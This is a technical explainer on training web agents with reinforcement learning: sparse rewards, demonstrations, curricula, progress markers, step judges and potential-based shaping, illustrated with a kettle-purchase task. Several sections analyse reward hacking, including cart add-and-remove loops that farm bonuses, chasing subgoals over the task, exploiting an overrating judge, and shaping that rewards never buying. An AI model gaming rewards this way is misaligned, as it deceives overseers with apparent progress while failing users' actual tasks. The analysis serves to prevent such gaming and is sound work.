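| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone helped on MiniWoB++, where the untrained model succeeded in 29.5% of attempts. On WorkArena, where the model started at 8.3%, reinforcement learning alone brought no gain on new goals and some improvement on new tasks. These results are consistent with how often every attempt in a group would fail. If all tasks were equally difficult, about 6% of groups of 8 attempts would fail entirely at a 29.5% success rate, compared with 50% at 8.3%. Demonstrations raised the WorkArena success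 rate to 28.4%, and reinforcement learning then added 7 percentage points.

Producing demonstrations mainly takes computing time on the large model, including time spent on failed attempts that the team throws away. Imitation alone needed about 11 exaFLOPs (11 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to reach its best score on new MiniWoB++ tasks, but switching to reinforcement learning partway through reached the same score with about 6. The best point to switch was early in the imitation phase, but not right at the start.

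Too much imitation, or the wrong kind, can limit what the agent learns afterwards. Wei and colleagues also tried demonstrations with long written reasoning. With these, the agent started reinforcement learning at 24.5% instead of 20.0%, but finished at only 30.3% instead of 33.9%. They suspect the model had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and explored less.

Demonstrations also require a teacher that can do the task. After both kinds of training, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved, which Vattikonda and colleagues attribute to the teacher's limits or the sparse reward.

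### Easier tasks first

Another way to raise p is to train on easier tasks first. The kettle agent could start by learning to buy any kettle, then one that holds at least 1.5 litres, and then the cheapest of those. Each version has its own instruction and binary check, so a near match still earns no reward.

WebGym uses a program to create easier versions of tasks by dropping groups of facts from the list that its judge checks. Most of the original tasks are already easy, which turned out to be useful. Training only on easy tasks reached 36.9%, while a mixture weighted towards harder ones reached 34.5%. Sampling evenly from all tasks, about 80% of which were easy, did best with 38.2%. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to variety, because there were far more easy tasks, on many more websites, and the agent overfitted to the few hard ones.

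Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, found a similar pattern on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency where an agent looks up information with six tools and writes an itinerary. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on sets of 1,000 requests. The model succeeded on 25.9% of test requests after training on only hard requests, 45.3% after only easy ones and 49.9% after a mixture.

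An ordered curriculum doesn't always help. Vattikonda and colleagues tried choosing tasks on which the agent's current average return was close to a set target. This helped when training started from the untrained model but hurt when the model had first been trained on demonstrations. They think this model had already mastered the easy tasks, so the method made it concentrate too much on the hard ones. For a curriculum, someone also has to write or generate the easier tasks and make sure each one has a reliable check.

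### Filtering, resampling and larger groups

Filtering removes dead groups, in which every rollout earned the same reward, before the model update. Vattikonda and colleagues found that this improved training in most settings because every update then used only informative rollouts. Filtering saves memory and computation during the update, but it doesn't save browser time, since the sessions have already run.

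Resampling replaces each dead group with a new one. This takes about 3 groups for each useful one at p = 0.05 and about 13 at p = 0.01, while at p = 0 every replacement is also dead.

Wu and colleagues compared standard GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. DAPO used 5% to 12% more GPU time. It raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.1% to 36.9%, but lowered it from 48.2% to 45.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 62.8% to 58.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These runs used graded rewards, which produce fewer ties than a binary reward, so the filter probably removed fewer groups, and the results are weak evidence about filtering with a purely binary reward.

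Larger groups make an all-fail result less likely but take proportionally more compute. To get the all-fail share below 10%, a team needs 45 rollouts per group at p = 0.05 and 230 at p = 0.01. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, larger groups don't produce more successes, and each batch covers fewer tasks. For a task with p = 0.01, 64 rollouts contain at least one success 47% of the time, whether they form one group or eight groups of 8.

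Training can also get an update from an all-fail group without a change to the check. A method from He and colleagues adds invented positive rewards when computing the group's average, so that all the real failures fall below it and training discourages them. Together with the matching correction for all-success groups, this raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 4 to 6 percentage points. Raw rewards of 1 and −1 also discourage every failure in an all-fail group, and Vattikonda and colleagues found that these worked better than group-relative advantages when training started from the untrained model. Neither method can distinguish an agent that nearly bought the right kettle from one that never left the homepage. That requires shaping, and a later section covers its effect inside all-fail groups.

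### Dense and sparse rewards on the same task

Wu and colleagues also compared four rewards, keeping the training data and other settings the same. A TravelPlanner itinerary succeeds only if it passes every common-sense check, such as not inventing facts, and meets every user requirement, such as staying within budget.

- The dense reward gives credit for the share of checks passed in each set, with extra credit for passing a whole set.
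- The semi-sparse reward gives credit only for passing a whole set, and more for passing both.
- The sparse reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward starts out dense and becomes sparse during training.

Every run started from a model already trained to imitate 1,198 successful rollouts, because the untrained models almost never succeeded. The table shows each model size's success rate on 1,000 test requests. The last three columns show average scores on seven sets of factual questions. The models answered these questions with a Wikipedia search tool and had not seen them in this training.

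| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

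The sparse reward was not the best at any model size, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it is not enough for long tasks. But it came second for the smallest and largest models, and it was never more than 3.3 points behind the best. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gaps of 1.1 and 1.9 points at 1.5B and 7B could easily be due to chance. The differences among the four rewards were small compared with the gain that any of them gave over demonstrations alone.

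The sparse reward worked even for the smallest model, which started with a 6.9% success rate. If the training requests were about as hard as the test requests, all 8 attempts would have failed in at least 56% of its groups at first. Wei and colleagues' untrained web agent started from a similar 6.1% but didn't improve, so the average success rate alone doesn't show whether training will work. The tasks and methods differ, but one plausible reason for the different results is that demonstrations had already taught the travel agent to write valid commands and follow a workable procedure.

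The results on factual questions are a reason for caution about dense rewards. At 7B, the model trained with the dense reward did best on travel but scored 5.2 points lower on the questions than the model trained only on demonstrations. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the details of the travel task. However, the model trained with the sparse reward also dropped 3.2 points, so density can't be the whole explanation. The semi-sparse reward preserved the model's general ability at 7B, but the model scored 3.9 points lower on travel than with the dense reward. None of these agents used a browser, and larger models may behave differently.

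### Deciding from a pilot run

A team can find out whether it needs shaping by measuring p for each task before training.

1. **Check the task itself.** If a scripted solver can't pass the success check, p will be zero for reasons that a better training signal can't fix.
2. **Run the untrained agent.** The step limit and sampling settings should match those planned for training. Eight rollouts are too few, since a task with p = 0.05 produces no success in two-thirds of such pilots. If 64 rollouts produce no success, p is probably below 5%. Bai and colleagues collected 1,800 rollouts in 30 minutes with 24 GPUs and 128 CPUs, so at that speed 64 rollouts on each of 100 tasks would take less than two hours.
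3. **Train on the terminal reward where p is moderate.** As a rough rule, this means between 0.1 and 0.9, where at least 57% of groups of 8 are mixed. Tasks above 0.9 need only occasional practice.
4. **Try the cheaper remedies where p is lower.** A small set of demonstrations is a good start if a stronger model or a person can do the task, and easier versions of the task can help if not. The team should then repeat the pilot. Suppose the kettle agent succeeds once in 64 attempts at first and 10 times after demonstrations. The estimated share of all-fail groups falls from 88% to 26%, and the terminal reward can do the rest.
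5. **Shape only the tasks where p stays near zero.** The 14 unsolved WorkArena tasks would be candidates. Even there, shaping helps only if the agent sometimes gets partway, because an agent that never finds a suitable kettle won't earn a reward for putting one in the cart either.

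## Choosing progress markers and checking that they track success

An agent that almost never finishes a task can still learn from progress markers, because some failed attempts meet more of them than others. The markers help only if meeting one brings the agent closer to passing the success check. The team therefore has to test candidate markers on recorded rollouts.

### Markers for the kettle task

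The kettle task has three markers. After every step, a program evaluates them by querying the test shop's database.

| Marker | What the query looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Right kettle | The cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres is in the cart or in an order placed during this rollout | 0.4 |
| Home address | The agent has chosen the home address at checkout, or the placed order carries it, and the first marker holds | 0.3 |
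| Correct order | Exactly one new order exists, for one of that kettle and nothing else, addressed to the home | 0.3 |

The potential Φ is the sum of the weights of the markers that hold. In a successful rollout, Φ rises from 0 to 0.4 when the agent puts the kettle in the cart, to 0.7 when the agent chooses the home address, and to 1 when the shop records the order. Φ stays the same between these events, however many steps the agent spends searching and comparing.

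The weights are a judgement. The first marker has the largest weight because finding the right kettle takes the most work. The third marker repeats four of the five conditions in the success check but leaves out the fifth, that no other record has changed. A rollout can therefore reach Φ = 1 and still fail, for example if the agent also signs the customer up for a newsletter.

A marker for opening the right kettle's page would reward the agent earlier, but an agent could earn it by opening every product page without paying attention to capacity. The marker would also still hold if the agent went on to buy a different kettle, because a page visit can't be undone.

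### Two traps

Suppose the first marker depended only on the cart's contents. When the agent places the order, the shop empties the cart and the first marker lapses. The address marker lapses too, because it holds only while the first one does. Φ loses 0.7 for the kettle and the address and gains 0.3 for the order, so it falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when the agent completes the task. An agent that stops just before ordering would end with a higher Φ than one that buys the kettle. The address marker would also lapse if it depended only on the checkout form, which the shop discards after the purchase. Each marker should therefore hold if either the temporary record or the permanent one that replaces it shows that the step was done.

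The other mistake is to use a marker that can be met without its prerequisite. If the address marker did not depend on what was in the cart, an agent could add any kettle, choose the home address and earn 0.3. The table shows Φ with and without the prerequisite.

| State of the shop's records | Φ without prerequisite | Φ with prerequisite | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-litre kettle in the cart, home address chosen | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
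| 1.2-litre kettle ordered to the home | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right kettle ordered to the office | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right kettle and a descaling kit ordered to the home | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right kettle alone ordered to the home | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can still work in a different order despite the prerequisite. If the shop lets it choose the address first, Φ stays at 0 until the right kettle is in the cart and then jumps to 0.7. A "buy now" button that skips the cart also works, since a placed order satisfies the first marker.

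The third and fourth rows show a limit of any marker of this kind. Once the agent has sent the right kettle to the office, it can't correct the mistake by placing a second order, because the check allows only one. Φ stays at 0.4 because it counts the conditions that hold now, whether or not success is still possible.

### Markers compiled from the site's records

Zhang and colleagues tested markers of this kind on their 500 generated websites, covering six domains, including shopping, banking and healthcare. The sites had 15 to 30 pages each and 6,842 tasks in total. Before training any agent, their software looked for broken links, invalid content, tasks with a missing step and contradictions between pages. Fixed rules found the simple defects, and language models looked for the rest. The software repaired the defects in order of dependency and stopped once no critical defect remained and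 a search had found a working sequence of actions for every task.

The first section's figures for feasible tasks (48.6% before the repairs, 94.8% after) came from the same search that guided the repairs, so the researchers checked a sample in two other ways. A separately written search program found 92.9% of the tasks feasible, and people replaying tasks by hand found 91.7%.

One of their examples shows why markers depend on these repairs. The task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. On the unrepaired site, the "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart record, so a marker that reads the cart could never hold. The product list gave the price as $24.99 and the product page gave $34.99. After the repairs, the markers checked whether:

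- the agent had visited the product
- its price met the limit
- the cart record contained it
- the checkout form was valid
- the order's status was "placed"

If the shop empties the cart after a purchase, the third of these has the weakness described above.

The reward uses the formula from the first section, with α = 0.5 for progress, a penalty of 0.2 for each rejected change to the records and a step cost of 0.01. The researchers chose these values using a separate set of validation sites. In the kettle task, without discounting, the step cost would total 0.2 by step 20. A correct purchase at that step would return 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, while an order that includes the descaling kit would return 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. Taking 30 steps without any progress would return −0.3.

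On sites held back from training, agents succeeded in 58.7% of attempts with the dense reward and 42.6% without it, averaged over three training runs. Keeping the dense reward but removing the check for impossible tasks reduced success to 38.5%. Removing the check therefore lowered success slightly more than removing the dense reward did. On unrepaired sites, the dense reward helped only to a limited extent because its progress markers relied on faulty records.

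The agents also did better on existing benchmarks without further training on them. Compared with a terminal reward on the same repaired sites, the dense reward raised success from 37.2% to 43.8% on WebShop and from 48.5% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++. The rise from 14.7% to 18.6% on a subset of WebArena is less certain, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

These agents were very small and chose each action from a list of the actions available on the page. A large language model has already learned that a purchase involves a cart and a checkout, so it may gain less from markers that reward these steps. The training gains also come from one team's own websites. A replication by another group, with a language model as the agent, would be much stronger evidence about the systems that companies now train.

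### Measuring whether progress predicts success

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their markers agree with the success check by running partly trained agents on held-out tasks and recording each rollout's final Φ and whether it succeeded. They compared Φ with two other progress scores, one that rewarded visible activity such as clicks and form edits, and one from a language model that judged the pages. Four measures summarise how well such a score tracks success.

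- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Spearman correlation** measures how closely the order of rollouts by score matches their order by outcome.
- **Expected calibration error** groups rollouts with similar scores, takes the gap between each group's average score and its success rate, and averages the gaps.
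- **High-progress failure rate** is the share of failures among rollouts whose final Φ is above 0.8.

The markers based on records did best. The activity score gave high values to many rollouts that had changed nothing useful in the database. The language model did better than the activity score, but it overestimated progress when a page looked right but a hidden field was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also found Φ well calibrated, meaning that rollouts with a final value of 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time. This is puzzling because they describe each marker as a necessary condition, and if every marker had to hold at the end, any rollout that finished at 0.7 would have failed. A likely explanation is that some markers, such as an item in the cart, are met during the task but no longer hold at the end.

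In the kettle task, no rollout that ends at 0.4 or 0.7 can succeed, so final values should not be expected to match success rates. An AUROC computed from final values is also automatically high, because every success ends at 1 and most failures end lower. It is more useful to measure how often the agent succeeds after reaching each level. Suppose a partly trained agent makes 200 attempts, and Φ never falls within an attempt.

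| Level of Φ reached | Rollouts | Of these, successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The success rate rises at each level, as it should. If it barely rose after some marker, meeting that marker would be a weak predictor of success, and rewarding it would mostly teach the agent to meet the marker. The team should also check that every successful rollout met every marker. A cart-only marker would fail this check, because it would not hold at the end of any of the 36 successful rollouts.

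The high-progress failure rate depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 covers the 40 rollouts that reached 1, of which 4 failed, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to include rollouts that ended at 0.7 raises the rate to 14 out of 50, or 28%. The lower threshold is more informative here because it includes agents that filled the cart and chose the address but never placed a correct order. A team with only a few markers should set the threshold just below the progress value of the last step before success.

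### Subgoals written by a language model

Someone has to write the queries that check each marker, and a live website has no records to query. A language model can instead write the subgoals and judge from the pages whether the agent has met them. Google DeepMind's MiRA does this (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the instruction and a screenshot of the first page and divides the task into subgoals, typically four. In one example, which resembles the kettle task, the user wants the cheapest card holder with room for at least 15 cards. The subgoals are to search for card holders, filter by capacity, sort by price and select the first result. This is a sensible route, but there are others. In a shop without a capacity filter, an agent would have to open the product pages to check capacity, and it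 could find the right item without meeting the second subgoal.

Wang and colleagues measured how common such mismatches are. The share of subgoals completed separated successful from failed rollouts fairly well (AUROC 0.84), and success became more likely with each additional subgoal. But 21% of the rollouts that completed every subgoal still failed. Only 60% of the successful rollouts had completed every subgoal, so a reward given only for completing the full list would have given no credit to the other 40%.

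These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers refined the subgoal-writing prompt against this kind of test and the rollouts came from an agent that MiRA had already trained. The test set may have been small, since the precision and recall exactly match 38 out of 48 and 38 out of 63.

### From subgoals to a learned progress model

MiRA trains a second model to estimate progress at every step, rather than rewarding subgoals directly. The training data are successful rollouts in which Gemini has marked the steps where the agent completed each subgoal. The target value rises linearly between these steps, and the last stretch runs to the end of the rollout.

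Suppose an agent completes the kettle task in 20 steps, with the right kettle in the cart at step 10, the home address chosen at step 14 and the order placed at step 18. With three equally weighted subgoals, the target is 0.17 at step 5, 0.33 at step 10, 0.67 at step 14 and 1 at step 20. The database markers would give 0 at step 5, whereas the learned model can reward the search before the agent finds anything. But the targets rise just as much for a wasted step as for a useful one, so the model has to learn to distinguish them by comparing many rollouts.

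The model also learns only from successful rollouts. Wang and colleagues chose this because failed rollouts often contain detours that make no real progress. But without examples of failures, such as an order with the wrong address, the model could easily rate such an order as nearly finished.

During reinforcement learning, the agent earns the reward for success plus α times the increase in estimated progress. The table shows success rates on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. All results use Google's open model Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) as the base.

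| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Demonstrations only | 30.9% |
| Demonstrations, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Demonstrations, then MiRA | 43.0% |

MiRA solved about 13 more tasks than WebRL, which relies on a terminal reward. The comparison is fair because both agents used the same base model, Gemma, although Wang and colleagues trained both themselves. WebRL had already reported similar success rates with other base models, so the result shows a gain on Gemma rather than a new level of performance.

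An ablation, which removes one component at a time, provides evidence that the progress model helps. Without it, the success rate levelled off at about 35%, close to WebRL's result. Another test varied the weight α on a set of validation tasks.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

A moderate weight α on the progress reward helped, but at α = 0.5 the agent did worse than with no progress reward. Wang and colleagues think the agent had begun to pursue subgoals at the expense of the task. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 without such a loss, but their markers, agents and training method were different, so a good value of α in one system is weak evidence of what will work in another.

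The kinds of failure changed too. After training on demonstrations alone, the agent got stuck partway in about 33% of rollouts. WebRL reduced this to about 25% and MiRA to about 21%, but the MiRA agent stopped at the wrong point more often, in about 31% of rollouts. The researchers saw this tendency in all the trained agents and partly blame the judge that decides success, which often accepted the right final page without checking the answer, a mistake that a progress reward can't correct.

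Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MiRA, like other forms of shaping, gives little help on tasks where the agent never reaches the first subgoal.

### Judges that score each step

A process reward model is trained to score individual steps instead of finished attempts. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built one for web agents. They collected human demonstrations and about 40,000 comparisons between a person's action and a worse alternative, then trained versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters on this data.

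Web-Shepherd first turns the instruction into a checklist. At each step, it reads the page and the proposed action, writes a short explanation and assigns probabilities to "yes", "in progress" and "no" for every item. An item's score is the probability of "yes" plus half the probability of "in progress", and the step's score is the average over all items. In the kettle task, the values might be as follows when the agent is about to add the right kettle to its cart.

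| Checklist item | "Yes" | "In progress" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest kettle of at least 1.5 litres | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Add it to the cart | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Choose the home address | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Place the order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step scores 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. Unlike a database marker, the judge can give credit for finding the cheapest kettle before any record changes, but it can also give credit for one that only looks like the cheapest.

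Kim and colleagues tested the judge by asking it to pick a person's action from five candidates at every step. On WebArena, the larger model made no mistakes in 85% of tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o using a checklist. On three sets of tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded human browsing, the larger model's figure was 51% to 61%. A judge that picks the best action at most steps can still make a mistake during a long task.

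They also used it to guide agents on WebArena-Lite. The agent proposed five actions at each step and took the one with the highest score.

| Agent | No judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Web-Shepherd (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.64% | 24.24% | 34.55% |
| GPT-4o | 31.52% | 26.67% | 39.39% |

Web-Shepherd helped both agents, while the weaker judge made GPT-4o worse. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own proposals without a checklist, its success rate fell to 15.75%.

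The judge's most common errors were misjudging what an action would lead to (such as not predicting that a scroll would reveal the answer), overlooking the effect of earlier actions, and inventing checklist items (such as a filter that the website didn't have).

None of these experiments used the scores to train an agent, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work. An agent has little room to exploit the judge's mistakes when the choice is among five proposals, but training gives it thousands of attempts to find them. A later section describes what happens when an agent over-optimises a learned judge.

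### Merging rollouts into a tree

A team can also estimate a step's value by comparing rollouts of the same task. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the final result to label every step can give the same action conflicting labels. Suppose two agents shopping for a kettle both sort the results by price. One buys the right kettle, and the other later picks the wrong address. Sorting is labeled correct in one rollout and incorrect in the other, although both agents did the same thing on the same page. The researchers found such conflicts in 38.71% of the data from one benchmark and 26.95% from another.

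Their method merges matching states into a tree whose branches are the actions that agents took. Two states match if their web addresses agree, apart from unimportant parameters, and either the screenshots are identical or the agents have taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. Because this rule doesn't use the site's records, it can merge states that differ in ways the page doesn't show. Two identical results pages would count as one state even if only one agent had a descaling kit in its cart.

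Each step then receives a reward with four parts:

- 1 if a model that reads images confirms that the action had the expected effect
- 1 if the action is in a valid format
- −1 if the agent has returned to an earlier state
- a subgoal term, weighted between 2 and 5, equal to the length of the shortest route divided by the steps taken so far plus the fewest steps still needed

If the shortest route to the kettle order takes 12 steps, an agent that has taken 6 of them has a subgoal term of 12 / (6 + 6) = 1. If a detour adds 6 steps before the agent reaches the same page, the term is 12 / (12 + 6) = 0.67. The term is also 1 on the first page, so it measures how direct the route is, not how much of the task is done. The remaining distance is estimated from the tree, so it depends on which routes earlier attempts found.

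Chen and colleagues trained the model on recorded rollouts to prefer the higher-scoring of two actions from the same state. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 26.8% to 38.4% on 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing the contradictory labels. A simpler method, which learns from labels of good and bad behaviour, reached 27.1% with the original labels and 34.4% with those from the tree. On a second test of 50 shopping tasks on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, the simpler method scored 77.6% and the full one 78.6%, a difference too small to show that either is better.

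### Choosing a source of progress

Database markers, model-written subgoals and learned judges have different strengths.

| | Database markers | Model-written subgoals | Learned step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Writing queries for each task, after which checks are cheap | A large model writes the subgoals and checks them throughout the rollout | Data and training at the start, then a smaller model runs at every step |
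| Coverage | Sites whose records the team can read | Any site with pages a model can interpret | Any such site, but accuracy varies between kinds of task |
| Auditability | A reviewer can recompute Φ from the log | A reviewer can read the subgoals but can't recompute the verdicts | A reviewer can read the checklist and explanation, but the score comes from the model's probabilities |
| Openness to gaming | The agent meets a condition that doesn't help with the task | The agent follows the listed steps or makes a page look right | The agent finds pages or actions that the judge overrates |

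The time and expense can be lower than they look. Zhang and colleagues' automated verification and repair took an average of 18 minutes per website, and a team can reuse each site for many tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o.

Database markers are the clear choice for the kettle task because the team owns the shop and the user's conditions correspond directly to records. A language model can save work by drafting the list of subgoals. The team can then turn each subgoal that concerns a lasting change into a query, and drop those that only describe one way of browsing, such as sorting by price. On a live site, the nearest substitute is to ask a judge the same narrow questions about the cart and the delivery address, and to have people label a sample of its answers before any count towards the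 reward.

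## Turning progress into reward without changing the goal

The simplest way to reward progress is to give a bonus for each helpful event. Suppose the kettle agent earns 0.1 whenever it adds an item to the cart, plus the usual 1 for a correct purchase. If it starts on the kettle's page and buys at once, it earns 1.1. If it keeps adding and removing the kettle instead, it can add it 15 times in its 30 steps and earn 1.5 without buying anything.

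The best plan under this reward is to loop 13 times and then buy the kettle in the last four steps, for a total reward of 2.4. A perfect learner would therefore still buy the kettle, but only after many useless steps. A real agent that rarely completes a purchase, however, will discover the loop long before it discovers that plan.

Deducting 0.1 for every removal would make the loop worthless. Potential-based shaping extends this idea to any measure of progress.

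### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed adding this amount to the reward for each step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

They proved that the addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Φ can be any function of the state, even a poor measure of progress. The theorem holds for any weight α on the shaping term, because αΦ is also a potential. The examples below use α = 1. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

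The proof for a finite rollout takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the three shaping payments are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a rollout of N steps,

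shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't influence the first state, so the last term can't make one policy better than another. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Because the shift in return is the same for all policies, shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Klassen (2016) points this out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.05 short without it.

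The second half of the theorem concerns necessity. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task. This could happen in some task, but it need not happen in every task. In the kettle task, for example, a single bonus of 0.1 for the right kettle would still leave a correct purchase as the best outcome. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

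### The loop with discounting

The cancellation depends on the factor γ in the formula. Suppose training uses γ = 0.99, and the agent puts the right kettle in the cart, which raises Φ from 0 to 0.4, then removes it on the next step.

| Step | Shaping with γ | Shaping without γ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the kettle | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.396 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| Remove it | 0.99 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
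| Value of the removal, discounted by one step | −0.396 | −0.396 |
| Total for the loop | 0 | 0.004 |

Without γ in the shaping term, every loop yields a small net gain, because the loss comes after the reward and is discounted more. Fifteen consecutive loops earn about 0.05 in total, far less than a purchase but more than a failed search. The net gain also grows with the delay, and is 0.038 if the agent removes the kettle ten steps after adding it.

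The correct formula prevents this by deducting a little reward at each step in between. While the kettle sits in the cart and nothing else changes, each step adds 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.004 to the reward. Removing these deductions, which a reviewer reading a log might mistake for a bug, would let the agent gain reward from the loop again.

With γ = 1, the two versions are identical, so a plain difference is safe in the kettle task's default setting. Otherwise, the discount factor in the shaping term must match the learner's. Published rewards for web agents do not always make this explicit. Zhang and colleagues reward the plain difference in Φ. Wang and colleagues describe MiRA's shaping reward as the change in estimated progress, although they quote the standard formula with γ as background. A team that copies such a reward and trains with γ below 1 should restore γ in the shaping term.

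### Why shaping resembles a head start

If shaping doesn't change which policy is best, it can only change how the learner gets there. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed how this works for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ to the initial Q-values.

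Potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values. Suppose two learners with γ = 0.99 both add the right kettle to the cart. The first receives shaping and starts with every Q-value at 0. It earns 0.396 for the step and estimates the later reward as 0, so it moves its Q-value for the step towards 0.396. The second receives no shaping but starts with Q-values of 0.4 in the state where the kettle is in the cart. It earns nothing for the step but estimates the discounted later reward as 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, so it makes the same update. Wiewiora showed by induction that the updates match for any sequence of experiences. The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state, as most common methods do.

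Shaping is thus a first guess about how promising each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. Wiewiora also warned that when an agent has to reach a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A badly chosen potential can have the same effect.

The proof covers Q-learning and closely related methods that update a table of values. A language model agent trained with PPO or GRPO has no such table, so the equivalence doesn't apply directly to web agents, though it is still a useful way to think about shaping.

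### The potential must be zero at the end

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(last state), which depends on the agent's actions because they determine the last state. In an infinite task with a bounded potential and γ below 1, this term goes to zero. Web rollouts end after a limited number of steps, so the term remains.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem with two endings. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them from a state with zero potential are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

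The same thing can happen in the kettle task. Suppose the agent has two ways of working, and γ = 1:

- The slow way always puts the right kettle in the cart and chooses the home address, but runs out of steps before it places the order. Φ ends at 0.7.
- The quick way buys the right kettle in 30% of attempts. In the rest it buys the wrong one, and Φ ends at 0.

On the success check alone, the quick way is better, averaging 0.3 against 0 for the slow way. If the agent keeps the final potential, the slow way earns 0.7 every time, while the quick way earns 2 (1 for success plus 1 for the potential) in 30% of attempts, or 0.6 on average. Shaping has reversed the order, so an agent that never buys anything now earns more. Lowering α to 0.5 would correct the order in this case, with 0.45 for the quick way and 0.35 for the slow one. But if the quick way succeeded only 20% of the time, it would average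 0.30, again less than the slow way's 0.35. A smaller weight makes such reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Grześ sets Φ to zero in the state where a rollout stops, even if it stops at the step limit. That state can keep its normal potential in rollouts that continue past it. In the slow rollout, the agent earns 0.4 for the kettle and 0.3 for the address, then loses 0.7 at the step limit, for a total of 0. In a successful rollout, it earns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, loses 1 when it stops, and receives 1 for success, for a total of 1. Both totals are the same as without shaping.

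Skipping the last shaping reward is not enough. Grześ had recommended this in earlier work but showed in 2017 that it fails, because the sum of shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state. In the slow rollout, the agent would still keep its 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues' reward, as applied to the kettle task in earlier sections, keeps the final potential. The agent can therefore learn from near misses, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

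### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed Φ. A team may want to adjust the weights of its markers halfway through training, or use a progress model that keeps learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each state's potential is the value it had when the agent visited:

F = γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(state, time of arrival there)

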